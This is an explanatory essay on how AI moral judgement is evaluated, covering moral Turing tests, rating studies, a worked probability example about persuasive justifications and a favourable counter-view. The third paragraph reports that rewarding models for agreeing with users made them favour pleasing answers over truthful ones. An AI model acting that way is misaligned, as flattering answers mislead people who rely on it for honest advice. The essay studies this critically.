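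In a *moral Turing test*, people read moral judgements without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. In some studies, such as *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), they guess the source, and in others they choose the better judgement. Seven of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed used some version of the test, and several found that people rated the models' answers equal to or better than human ones.

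Whether people can tell an AI's text from a person's is weak evidence of the quality of either. If they can't, this shows only that the texts are written alike, and if they can, they may have noticed only that one is longer or more polished. Revealing the source is also a problem, because *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's reactions to an AI's moral verdicts depend on their general attitude to AI and on whether the verdict fits what they already believe.

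High ratings are evidence that people like the advice, but much weaker evidence that it is right. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist quoted by Scientific American, notes that such dilemmas seldom have a clear right answer and has doubts about crowdsourced ratings of ethical advice. Training may also directly make the advice appealing. Oh and Demberg describe how rewarding models for answers that match users' beliefs has led them to favour pleasing answers over truthful ones. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, rewarding well-argued answers made a model more decisive without improving its judgement.

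A convincing justification is evidence for a verdict only if correct verdicts come with convincing justifications more often than incorrect ones do. Suppose 80% of a model's verdicts are correct, and it writes something convincing for 95% of the correct ones and 90% of the others. (These figures are invented.) The probability that a convincingly argued verdict is correct is

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

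so the justification has added about one percentage point. For a less fluent writer who is convincing in 80% of correct cases but only 30% of incorrect ones, the same calculation gives 0.91. Fluency makes a good argument less informative. Researchers could measure this by having a model argue for both verdicts on each case and asking people which argument is better. If people like the two about equally, their ratings can't help anyone choose the verdict.

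Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more favourable. It suggests that today's best models probably reason about morality better than the median person, and invites doubters to try one on their own dilemmas. This view has some merit, because a reader can check an argument without knowing how the model produced it. For example, a model's answer may include the fact that a friend turned down other help because of your promise, which is a good reason to keep the promise.

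But this depends on somebody reading the argument, and nobody does that for an agent that judges thousands of its own actions. A good argument also doesn't help much when the question is what a particular society expects. For example, a model could argue persuasively for banning books from church, and Americans would still think it fine to read there.
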